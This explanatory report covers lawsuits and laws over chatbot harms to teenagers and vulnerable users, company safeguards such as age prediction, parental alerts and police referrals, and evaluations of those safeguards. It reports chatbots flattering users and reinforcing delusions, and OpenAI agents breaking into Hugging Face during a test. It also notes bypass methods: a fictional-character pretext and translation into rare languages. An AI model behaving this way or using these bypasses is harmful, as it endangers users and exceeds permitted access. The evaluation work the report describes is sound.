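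The order's exception for children is narrow. The order told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, but not lawful state protections for child safety. It did not put the same limit on the new task force that would challenge state laws in court. The exception also wouldn't cover a state law that protected adults from delusions or sycophancy. It may or may not cover SB 243's suicide protocol, which applies to users of every age.

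A draft Senate bill from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### The states as plaintiffs

States can also act under existing laws. Kentucky sued Character Technologies under state consumer-protection and data-privacy laws on 8 January 2026, a day after the company's settlement with Garcia and other families became public. The state accused the company of endangering children and misleading the public about the app's safety. A settlement with families doesn't stop a state from suing over the same product, because families can't give up the state's claim.

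In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general had begun investigating the company that spring over the shooting at Florida State University. British Columbia, where the Tumbler Ridge shooting took place, sued in September.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their coordinated suits on 14 October. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which also reports that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The Republican attorneys general were suing an AI company while a president of their own party was trying to limit state regulation of AI. General consumer-protection law may be harder for the federal government to override than a statute written for chatbots.

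The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Bernard and Hendrix found that the complaints also cite bad tax advice and harm to critical thinking. The states argue that OpenAI falsely presented itself as safe, citing its largely abandoned non-profit status, its unkept promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The separate claims about children's data rest partly on state privacy laws, such as Montana's.

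OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for different age groups, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect.

### Why deception rather than wrongful death

A state usually can't bring a wrongful-death claim on a family's behalf, but it can sue in its own right under consumer-protection laws. These laws normally cover both goods and services, so the state doesn't need a court to decide that ChatGPT is a product. It can focus on what OpenAI told the public, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims. Penalties can also add up quickly. If a law allowed $5,000 per violation and a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the total would be $500 million.

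Meta's losses had shown that suing could work. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) linked the new suits to Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

But the approach has weaknesses. A court may regard a word like "trustworthy" as ordinary sales talk, too vague to be false. OpenAI can also point out that in August 2025 it publicly admitted its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, though the states can use the same admission to argue that its earlier assurances were misleading. And a company can correct a deception by changing what it says about a product, without changing the product. The states, however, have asked the courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

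### From chatbots to autonomous agents

Some of the October claims have little to do with conversation. The states allege that OpenAI's "rogue" agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, committed computer crimes or acted against their users' wishes. They cite the company's admissions about a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Iowa makes OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count. Some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge would find that condition hard to enforce because researchers have no agreed test for alignment.

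The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A foreseeability claim fits these facts better than a deception claim does, because Hugging Face wasn't a customer who had trusted a promise about ChatGPT. A state alleging deception has to argue that the incident shows OpenAI misled other people about how well it controlled its systems.

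## What did the companies change, and why?

Companies began changing their chatbots before any of these laws took effect. Character Technologies announced new safeguards within a day of Megan Garcia's suit in October 2024, about a year before New York's law took effect. The table lists the main changes alongside related legal and political events.

| Date | Legal or political event | Company change |
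|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI announces crisis-line messages and other safeguards |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies (9th) | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers (12th) |
| March 2025 | None | Character.AI offers parents a weekly summary of their child's use |
| April 2025 | None | OpenAI begins to withdraw a sycophantic GPT-4o update (28th) |
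| August 2025 | Press reveals Meta's chatbot rules (14th); Raines sue OpenAI (26th) | OpenAI publishes its safety plans (26th); Meta restricts chatbot conversations with teenagers (29th) |
| September 2025 | FTC orders (11th); Senate hearing (16th) | OpenAI announces age prediction (16th), tests routing, and launches parental controls (29th) |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 (13th); senators introduce the GUARD Act (28th) | Meta announces parental controls for AI characters (17th); Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s (29th) |
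| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI (6th); New York's law takes effect | Character.AI's ban takes effect (25th) |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general write to 13 AI companies | OpenAI publishes behaviour rules for under-18s; Anthropic describes its crisis safeguards |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect (1st); families and Character Technologies announce a settlement (7th) | OpenAI launches age prediction (20th); Meta says it will suspend teenagers' access to AI characters (23rd) |
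| February 2026 | Tumbler Ridge shooting; Canadian ministers question OpenAI | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT (13th); OpenAI makes commitments on police referrals (26th) |
| March and April 2026 | Joel Gavalas sues Google | Google redesigns Gemini's crisis message; OpenAI describes how it handles violent users (28 April) |
| May 2026 | None | OpenAI launches alerts to an adult's trusted contact (7th) |
| July 2026 | Coordinated suits against OpenAI reach about two dozen | OpenAI starts telling parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence |
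| August 2026 | California legislators negotiate Adam's Law | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens (18th) |
| September and October 2026 | British Columbia and eight US states sue OpenAI | OpenAI announces new limits on violence and weapons (30 October) |

### Character.AI: from warnings to a ban

In October 2024 Character Technologies said its app now showed a crisis-line message when a user typed certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. It also promised to make sexual content less likely for minors, notify people who had been chatting for an hour, and remind users more clearly that the characters were not real. The company said it had added the crisis message recently, after six months of work on safety. If that is right, Garcia's suit may explain when the company made the announcement, but not why it added the message.

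The separate model for teenagers came three days after the Texas suit, though the company said it had spent the previous month building the model. It avoided romance more firmly than the adult model, and classifiers checked both what the user wrote and what the character replied. But the company relied on the age that users gave when they signed up, so a child who claimed to be an adult got the adult model. The weekly email to parents, which followed in March 2025, listed how long a teenager had spent on the app and with which characters, but not what they had said.

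All these measures were meant to make characters safer for teenagers to talk to. On 29 October 2025 the company gave up on that approach and announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit. It also introduced age checks, since a ban that relied on self-declared ages would have been easy to evade. Teenagers could still use the app for other features, such as videos and interactive stories.

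### OpenAI after the Raine suit

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a long post about its safeguards. It had planned to wait until after its next major update, but said "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to share more now. The post listed several features the company was planning or considering. OpenAI launched parental controls within five weeks, and a way for adults to name a trusted contact after more than eight months. It does not appear to have launched another, a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT.

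Within three weeks, OpenAI changed its policy on involving the police. In the August post, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. On 16 September, the day Matthew Raine testified to the Senate, OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it might involve the police if a teenager was in acute distress and it couldn't reach a parent.

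In December 2025 OpenAI added a set of principles for under-18s to the Model Spec. Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, linked the change to growing pressure over how teenagers use chatbots. In August 2026 OpenAI combined the protections into ChatGPT for Teens. It had already restricted romantic role-play for under-18s, but under the updated rules in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026), the chatbot should not use any romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI also added parental alerts about eating disorders and began publishing tests of how its models answer teenagers on sensitive subjects.

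OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying customers within days because users objected. It removed the model again in February 2026 and did not bring it back.

### How age prediction works

ChatGPT's system for estimating age has changed since January 2026. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, describes the current version, which works roughly like this:

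1. A user who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens.
2. For other accounts, a model estimates whether the user is under 18. It considers signals such as the general topics they discuss, when they use ChatGPT and how old the account is.
3. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections. OpenAI has said that it also does this when it is unsure.
4. An adult can object by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a separate verification company. Persona passes on a date of birth or age estimate, but not the images, and deletes them within seven days.
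5. OpenAI stops making predictions about an account that Persona has verified. It keeps checking the others, so an account can move into the teenage version later.

The system can mistake a minor for an adult, or an adult for a minor. The Decoder, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in 2026 that the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the error rate for adults, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version.

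A worked example shows why the second rate matters. Suppose that 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week, of whom 100 million are under 18. The number of minors the system misses is 100 million times its error rate for minors, and the number of adults it restricts is 900 million times its error rate for adults. The error rates below are assumptions, apart from the reported 12%:

| Assumed setting | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of restricted accounts |
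|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: misses 20% of minors, restricts 2% of adults | 20 million | 18 million | 18% |
| Middle: misses 12% of minors, restricts 5% of adults | 12 million | 45 million | 34% |
| Strict: misses 5% of minors, restricts 12% of adults | 5 million | 108 million | 53% |

Adults outnumber minors nine to one in this example, so catching another 1% of minors protects 1 million people, while misclassifying another 1% of adults restricts 9 million. Under the strict setting, most people in the teenage version would be adults. The true numbers also depend on how many teenagers give their real age, since the system doesn't have to predict it for them.

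Some of the system's mistakes are easier to correct than others. An adult wrongly treated as a minor has a reason to complain and can send a selfie. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult may prefer it that way, and will keep being treated as one unless new signals change the estimate. This favors a stricter setting, but then more adults would be wrongly flagged and asked for a face scan or an identity document.

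### How a warning reaches a parent or friend

Once a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, trained staff review any case in which ChatGPT's monitoring software detects possible signs of acute distress. If they share the concern, the parent gets an email, text message or phone notification, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). OpenAI tells parents only what it thinks they need to know to keep the child safe.

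The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests in which more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alert. OpenAI responded that alerts can take several hours to activate after accounts are linked, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

The version for adults, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes, has more steps because the user has to agree to it first:

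1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept.
2. If the monitoring software finds talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. It also suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
3. A small team reviews the case, and aims to do so in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. It contains no details of the chat.

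Both systems work only if someone sets them up before a crisis. Adam Raine's parents thought he was using ChatGPT for homework, so they might not have linked their accounts. Zane Shamblin was an adult, so he would have had to choose a contact himself, and he could have removed that person at any time.

### How routing works

In September 2025 OpenAI said it had recently introduced a router, software that picks either a fast model or a slower reasoning model based on what a conversation is about. It planned to have the router also send conversations to a reasoning model when the system detected signs of acute distress, even if the user had selected a different model. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think through its safety rules before answering, and in its tests these models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to trick.

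OpenAI began testing this later that month. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked.

In a conversation like Adam's, GPT-4o might have helped with the homework and flattered him, and another model would have taken over when he mentioned suicide. Routing let OpenAI keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another four months without having it handle the most dangerous moments, if the system recognised them. But routing doesn't make GPT-4o less sycophantic, and someone calmly describing a discovery they think will change physics may show no distress for the system to detect.

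### When OpenAI tells the police

Until the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the public knew little about how OpenAI decided whether to report a violent user. In August 2025 the company had said only that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed on 21 February that OpenAI had not reported the account it banned in June 2025. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Edelson represents the Raines, so it is not neutral, but it was summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had partly confirmed.

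Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and the government threatened legislation unless the company made changes, The Logic reported. Two days later Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. O'Leary (2026) said the company had not reported the account because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user might not mention a target, a weapon and a time, and that it would have told the police about the account under the new criteria.

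O'Leary dated that change to "several months ago", before the shooting. In the letter, OpenAI also made new commitments to set up a direct contact for the Canadian police, get better at spotting banned users who return, and periodically review how sensitive its detection software is. OpenAI had found the attacker's second account only after the name became public.

By April 2026 OpenAI had made its public description of the policy firmer, from saying that it "may" refer a case to saying that it notifies the police when conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A few days earlier, Sam Altman had apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not having reported the account. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out that OpenAI's description of the policy did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

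It is hard to know how much has changed in practice. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, and *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that it gave no breakdown by country or result. The company has promised a fuller report in early 2027. The public also cannot judge whether the attacker's messages met the old criteria. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

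OpenAI also announced in October that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems even if they show no sign of violent intent. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may suspend an account after several such chats, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The Raines had asked a court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide methods, but the change OpenAI announced was for conversations about violence.

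### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta acted after the leak of its internal rules on romantic conversations with children. It confirmed that the rules were genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. On 29 August 2025 it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In October it announced that parents would be able to block private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026, shortly before its trial in New Mexico, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use its general assistant.

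Google opened Gemini, then called Bard, to teenagers in November 2023 with extra restrictions for them, almost a year before anyone sued over a chatbot death. In April 2026, a month after the Gavalas suit, it redesigned Gemini's crisis message so that users could reach a hotline with one tap.

Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be adults. In December 2025 it described a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk and shows the user a banner with crisis resources. It also said it had been testing its models for sycophancy since 2022. No family appears to have sued Anthropic over a death before it described these measures.

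### What caused the changes?

The best evidence of the companies' motives would be internal documents that show who proposed each safeguard, when, and why the company adopted or delayed it. Discovery in the San Francisco cases may produce such documents, but they do not appear to be public yet. The public court papers mostly show what the families asked for. That leaves the companies' statements, the order of events and comparisons between firms.

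The Raines' lawsuit gives OpenAI a reason to present new features as routine progress rather than a response to Adam's death. California normally bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, so that defendants are not afraid to make repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state supreme court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT counts as a product under the law, the Raines may be able to cite parental controls to a jury as evidence that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI also takes a risk if it says the work began earlier, because that suggests the company already knew of a problem.

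With those cautions, the changes can be sorted by how well outside pressure explains them:

| Change | Does outside pressure explain it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's removal of its rules on romance with children | Yes | Meta acted after Reuters asked about them |
| OpenAI's direct contact for Canadian police | Yes | O'Leary wrote that the ministers had requested it |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | Yes | The company cited regulators' questions and news reports |
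| Timing of OpenAI's August 2025 post | Yes | OpenAI said recent cases had made it publish early |
| OpenAI's limits on violence, October 2026 | Probably | They followed suits over two shootings and address similar risks |
| Parental controls in ChatGPT | Partly | They came five weeks after the Raine suit, but OpenAI says work began earlier |
| Trusted contacts for adults | Partly | OpenAI raised the idea on the day of the Raine suit; the main chatbot laws did not require it |
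| Age prediction | Partly | OpenAI announced it on the day of the Senate hearing, but also wanted it for adult content |
| OpenAI's looser criteria for police referrals | Unclear | OpenAI dates them to before the Tumbler Ridge shooting |
| Retirement of GPT-4o | Weakly | OpenAI cited low use and had tried to retire it before the Raine suit |
| Withdrawal of the sycophantic update, April 2025 | No lawsuit or law explains it | OpenAI acted within days of users' complaints, before any family had sued it over a death |

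Character.AI's ban is the clearest case of a company giving something up. SB 243, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier, did not require it. The GUARD Act would, but senators introduced it only the day before the announcement, so the bill itself came too late to be the cause. The company's statement doesn't mention lawsuits, but six were pending or about to be filed, and a judge had already let most of Garcia's claims proceed. It is impossible to separate the effects of these suits from those of the FTC's orders and the press coverage, since the suits had produced much of the coverage. The company also risked losing few of its users, as its chief executive said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of them.

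It is harder to tell why OpenAI added parental controls. The company said in September 2025 that it had begun building features for families earlier that year. That is believable, because linking accounts, changing settings and arranging human review is a lot to design in the five weeks between the Raine suit and the launch. But litigation could still have been the cause. Garcia had sued Character Technologies in October 2024, and OpenAI's staff could have seen that winter that their own company might be next. The Raine suit may only have sped up the launch of controls that Garcia's suit had helped to prompt.

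OpenAI also had a commercial motive for age prediction. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content, which would have been hard to do without a way to keep children out. OpenAI later postponed that plan indefinitely but kept age prediction, so adult content was evidently not the only reason for it. Other companies were also moving toward age prediction. YouTube began estimating the ages of its American users two weeks before the Raines sued, amid a much wider argument about children and the internet.

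The November 2025 suits all concerned GPT-4o, but they do not seem to have been the main reason OpenAI retired it. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and it retired several other old models at the same time. It also kept GPT-4o available to outside developers, which would be odd if it had decided the model was too dangerous to use. The suits may still have made the decision easier, since keeping the model in ChatGPT each extra month risked more injuries and lawsuits.

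Comparing companies helps a little in explaining the changes. Anthropic added crisis banners without facing a lawsuit over a death, so a company doesn't need such a suit to act. But it described the banners two weeks before SB 243 began requiring a suicide protocol, and it could see what was happening to OpenAI. A suit against one company evidently doesn't restrain all the others, even when they sell something similar. In July 2025, with Garcia's case well under way, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched Ani, a flirtatious animated companion.

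New laws and company changes can influence each other. ChatGPT for Teens launched about three weeks before Newsom signed Adam's Law, and both address romance, claims of consciousness and emotional dependence. OpenAI may have been preparing for a law it expected to pass. But it had also helped write the ballot measure from which the bill grew, and it supported the final version, so some of the law's requirements may match what OpenAI was already willing to build. Influence may also have run both ways in the partnership with the American Psychological Association that OpenAI announced on 6 August 2026. Mitch Prinstein had represented the association at the Senate hearing a year earlier and called for tougher rules, so OpenAI was now working with some of the people who had pressed it to change.

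## Do the changes prevent harm or only fix publicised failures?

A company can stop a chatbot from repeating the failure that a lawsuit publicised without making it much safer. Five tests help to separate a narrow patch from a durable change. A durable safeguard should:

- work when a user hints at suicide or gives a cover story, as well as when they mention it outright
- hold up over hundreds of messages
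- work in languages other than English
- cover related dangers, such as delusions, eating disorders and drug advice
- survive the arrival of a new model.

Nobody appears to have put one product through all five, but OpenAI and outside researchers have measured parts of them.

### What OpenAI measured

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced unsatisfactory answers by about 65% in conversations involving psychosis or mania, about 65% in those involving suicide or self-harm, and about 80% in those involving emotional reliance on the chatbot. It counted an answer as unsatisfactory if it did not fully comply with the company's own guidelines. OpenAI estimated the reductions from real conversations, comparing the version it launched on 3 October with the one from 15 August.

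OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a 65% fall could be from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the roughly 1.2 million people a week who showed signs of suicidal planning got one relevant answer, the first fall would leave 84,000 unsatisfactory answers a week and the second 4,200. The 65% estimate also depends on OpenAI's software recognising which conversations are sensitive, and ChatGPT probably does worst when the danger is hard to recognise.

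OpenAI also tested both versions on deliberately difficult conversations, with another model as the grader. The scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) are the share of answers that did not break its rules:

| Subject | August version | October version | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
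| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

The two largest gains were on new tests, which OpenAI had built around cases that its existing models handled badly. This exaggerates the improvement. If a teacher picks out the questions that one student got wrong, a second student will usually do better on them, even if both are equally good. OpenAI also used the same guidelines to train the model and to track its performance. The self-harm scores improved less, and the October version still broke the rules on 11% of the difficult prompts about self-harm instructions, which OpenAI had been training its models to refuse since early 2023.

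Psychiatrists and psychologists working with OpenAI saw smaller gains when they rated more than 1,800 answers. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o. This comparison is more relevant to the lawsuits because many of them concern GPT-4o.

Outside evidence suggests that ChatGPT changed that autumn. In early October, for *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the version of GPT-5 offered to outside developers, using another model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, as bad behaviour. In mid-August, another researcher had found about the reverse using the same 14 opening prompts. The 3 October update may explain the difference. But OpenAI had not changed the model's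 name, so a good test result may not apply to the version people are using a few weeks later.

### Hints, cover stories and persistence

Adam Raine allegedly got past ChatGPT's safeguards by saying he was creating a fictional character. A safeguard that reacts only to plain statements might not have helped him.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of indirect warning signs. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot models. Another model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. In about half the conversations, the researchers told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and gave it safety instructions based on OpenAI's principles for under-18s.

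The instructions reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures over emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and those over romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and to self-harm about 75% of the time. The biggest improvements were in dependence and romance, which the instructions had told the chatbots to avoid, so the results are consistent with a narrow fix.

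When the simulated teenager objected to a refusal, failure rates for drug misuse and mental health diagnosis also rose, each by about 12 percentage points. With the safety instructions, the rise was only 4 points for drug misuse but still 10 for diagnosis.

Some models save the reasoning they write before they reply, which helps to show where they go wrong. When that reasoning identified a risk but did not include every step the criteria required, 58% of replies failed, hardly better than the 66% that failed when it missed the risk altogether. When it included every required step, 14% failed. Better detection of warning signs would therefore fix only part of the problem, because the chatbot also has to plan the right response. In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified the risk but skipped or delayed a required step, almost always because the teenager had refused help.

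These percentages are higher than the chance of a failure in a single chat, because Mock and colleagues counted a scenario as a failure if the chatbot failed in any of its roughly nine versions. No real teenagers took part, and the grading model's agreement with clinicians on whether a reply was adequate was only moderate.

A smaller study, *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), found the same weakness with metaphor. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues had a simulated user end a long, delusional conversation by describing suicide as a kind of transformation. GPT-4o treated it as a new beginning. When the researchers repeated the prompt five times with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, it affirmed the idea four times and hedged once.

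### Why long conversations are hard

In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Even without degradation, a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If each reply is safe 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that 300 replies are all safe is about 5%. At 99.9% per reply, it is about 74%. Adam Raine and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, so he could have received 300 replies in less than a day.

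Unsafe replies tend to cluster in certain conversations. Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model writes the next one, so a model that has just endorsed a delusion is more likely to endorse it again. Users also differ, and most never mention suicide. Suppose that each conversation has 300 replies and that 1% of all replies are unsafe. If failures were independent, about 5% of conversations would contain no unsafe replies. If the failures all fell in 2% of conversations, where half the replies were unsafe, 98% of conversations would contain no unsafe replies, but each of the others would contain about 150. The average score per reply would be 99% in both cases.

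Models adapt to patterns in the earlier text of a conversation, and they give those patterns more weight as relevant material builds up. This is useful when a user wants a consistent writing style. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at once, so it soon lost the start of a conversation. Some current models can take in hundreds of times as much, so a user's delusion can become the main basis for the model's replies.

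In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of longer chat histories, using real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They gave each model part of a conversation and had it write the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with up to 20 messages of history, and 41.1% of the time when the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

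However, this deterioration isn't inevitable. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models 0, 50 or 116 turns of the same delusional conversation, and trained raters scored their next replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average risk rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more as the history grew, apparently because it gave them more evidence that the user was unwell. The study used one invented conversation and usually one reply per prompt, so the scores are rough, but it shows that developers can build models that become more careful as a conversation gets longer.

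The timing of a failure can matter as much as its frequency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a simulated 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis averaged 6.76, which looks mediocre rather than dangerous, but it fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, when the teenager was disclosing the self-harm, and in two of five runs GPT-4o missed the crisis. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn, then less and less often. GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on, which makes more sense if the user is getting worse.

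OpenAI said in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations, but it did not say how long the conversations were. Most outside tests are short. An early one, in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), ran for 12 turns, and the SAFE-Teen conversations stopped at 20 exchanges. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that existing designs cannot detect a user's gradual decline into psychosis. People in the documented cases exchanged hundreds or thousands of messages, often over weeks and with the chatbot's memory switched on. Moore and colleagues could not include memory in their test.

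### Other languages

There is little evidence on whether the recent safeguards work outside English. OpenAI's October 2025 results had no breakdown by language. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into less common languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards. OpenAI has replaced that model several times, but safeguards are still harder to build for such languages because developers have far less text and fewer expert reviewers in them.

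Most tests of how chatbots handle suicide risk have not caught up. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) offers a free test that clinicians helped design, with 100 simulated users and conversations of up to 30 turns. Running it on one company's model costs about $220, so expense is not a good reason to skip it. But the test exists only in English, and the researchers warn against translating it automatically because people hint at suicide differently in different languages.

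*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines real conversations from four countries in the Global South. In all four, the share of high-risk answers rose with each main model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The newer models did not necessarily cause the rise, because a language model did the scoring and people may have asked harder questions as they came to trust ChatGPT more. In risky answers where earlier chats had revealed something important about the user, ChatGPT used that information to adjust its tone and content but added no warning or referral. Most of these tests were designed for American users, but Mathias Habib, whose father is suing OpenAI, was a Lebanese teenager who lived far from the United States.

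### Related harms

OpenAI's standard tests before a release now cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. In May 2026, it also gave ChatGPT a way to track danger that builds up over time, but limited this tracking to self-harm and harm to others. It would not cover someone whose delusions grow without any mention of violence or suicide.

In November 2025 Common Sense Media and a Stanford University psychiatry laboratory reported on tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with simulated teenagers. The chatbots usually responded well to open statements about suicide in short exchanges. They did much worse with signs of psychosis, mania or eating disorders, especially when the signs emerged gradually. The testers concluded that companies had concentrated on suicide and self-harm, which had received most of the publicity.

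In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 29% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, but 45% about substance abuse and 54% about eating disorders. The study used single prompts and compared OpenAI's models with Ash, a rival chatbot for mental health support, which did far better. The comparison with Ash needs independent confirmation, but the differences between subjects are less likely to depend on who ran the test.

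### Do the gains survive a new model?

Retraining can leave a new model without a safeguard that its predecessor had. OpenAI's newer models do better than older ones on some tests and worse on others. After GPT-5 launched in August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent it and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. The group judged 52 of GPT-4o's answers harmful and 63 of GPT-5's. OpenAI objected that the test did not cover improvements it made in October.

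| Test | What it measured | Result, older to newer |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Bad behaviour per reply in the ChatGPT app | GPT-5 showed a third as much as GPT-4o |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Average risk with a delusional user, from 0 to 3 | GPT-4o 1.51, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.12 |
| Moore and colleagues | Replies showing delusion-related behaviour | GPT-4 Turbo 32%, GPT-4o 50%, GPT-5.4 16% |
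| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Harmful answers to 120 prompts | GPT-4o 43%, GPT-5 53% |
| *Beyond Simulations* | Harmful answers about suicide and self-harm | GPT-5 12%, GPT-5.1 44%, GPT-5.2 29% |
| *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* | High-risk health answers in four countries | Rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 |

The newer models are clearly better on the first three tests, which concern delusions and flattery, the faults that made GPT-4o notorious. The record is worse on the last three, which mostly concern what information a chatbot gives out. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, only weeks after announcing the fall of 65% to 80%. If the result in *Beyond Simulations* is right, part of the improvement on self-harm may have been lost in that release.

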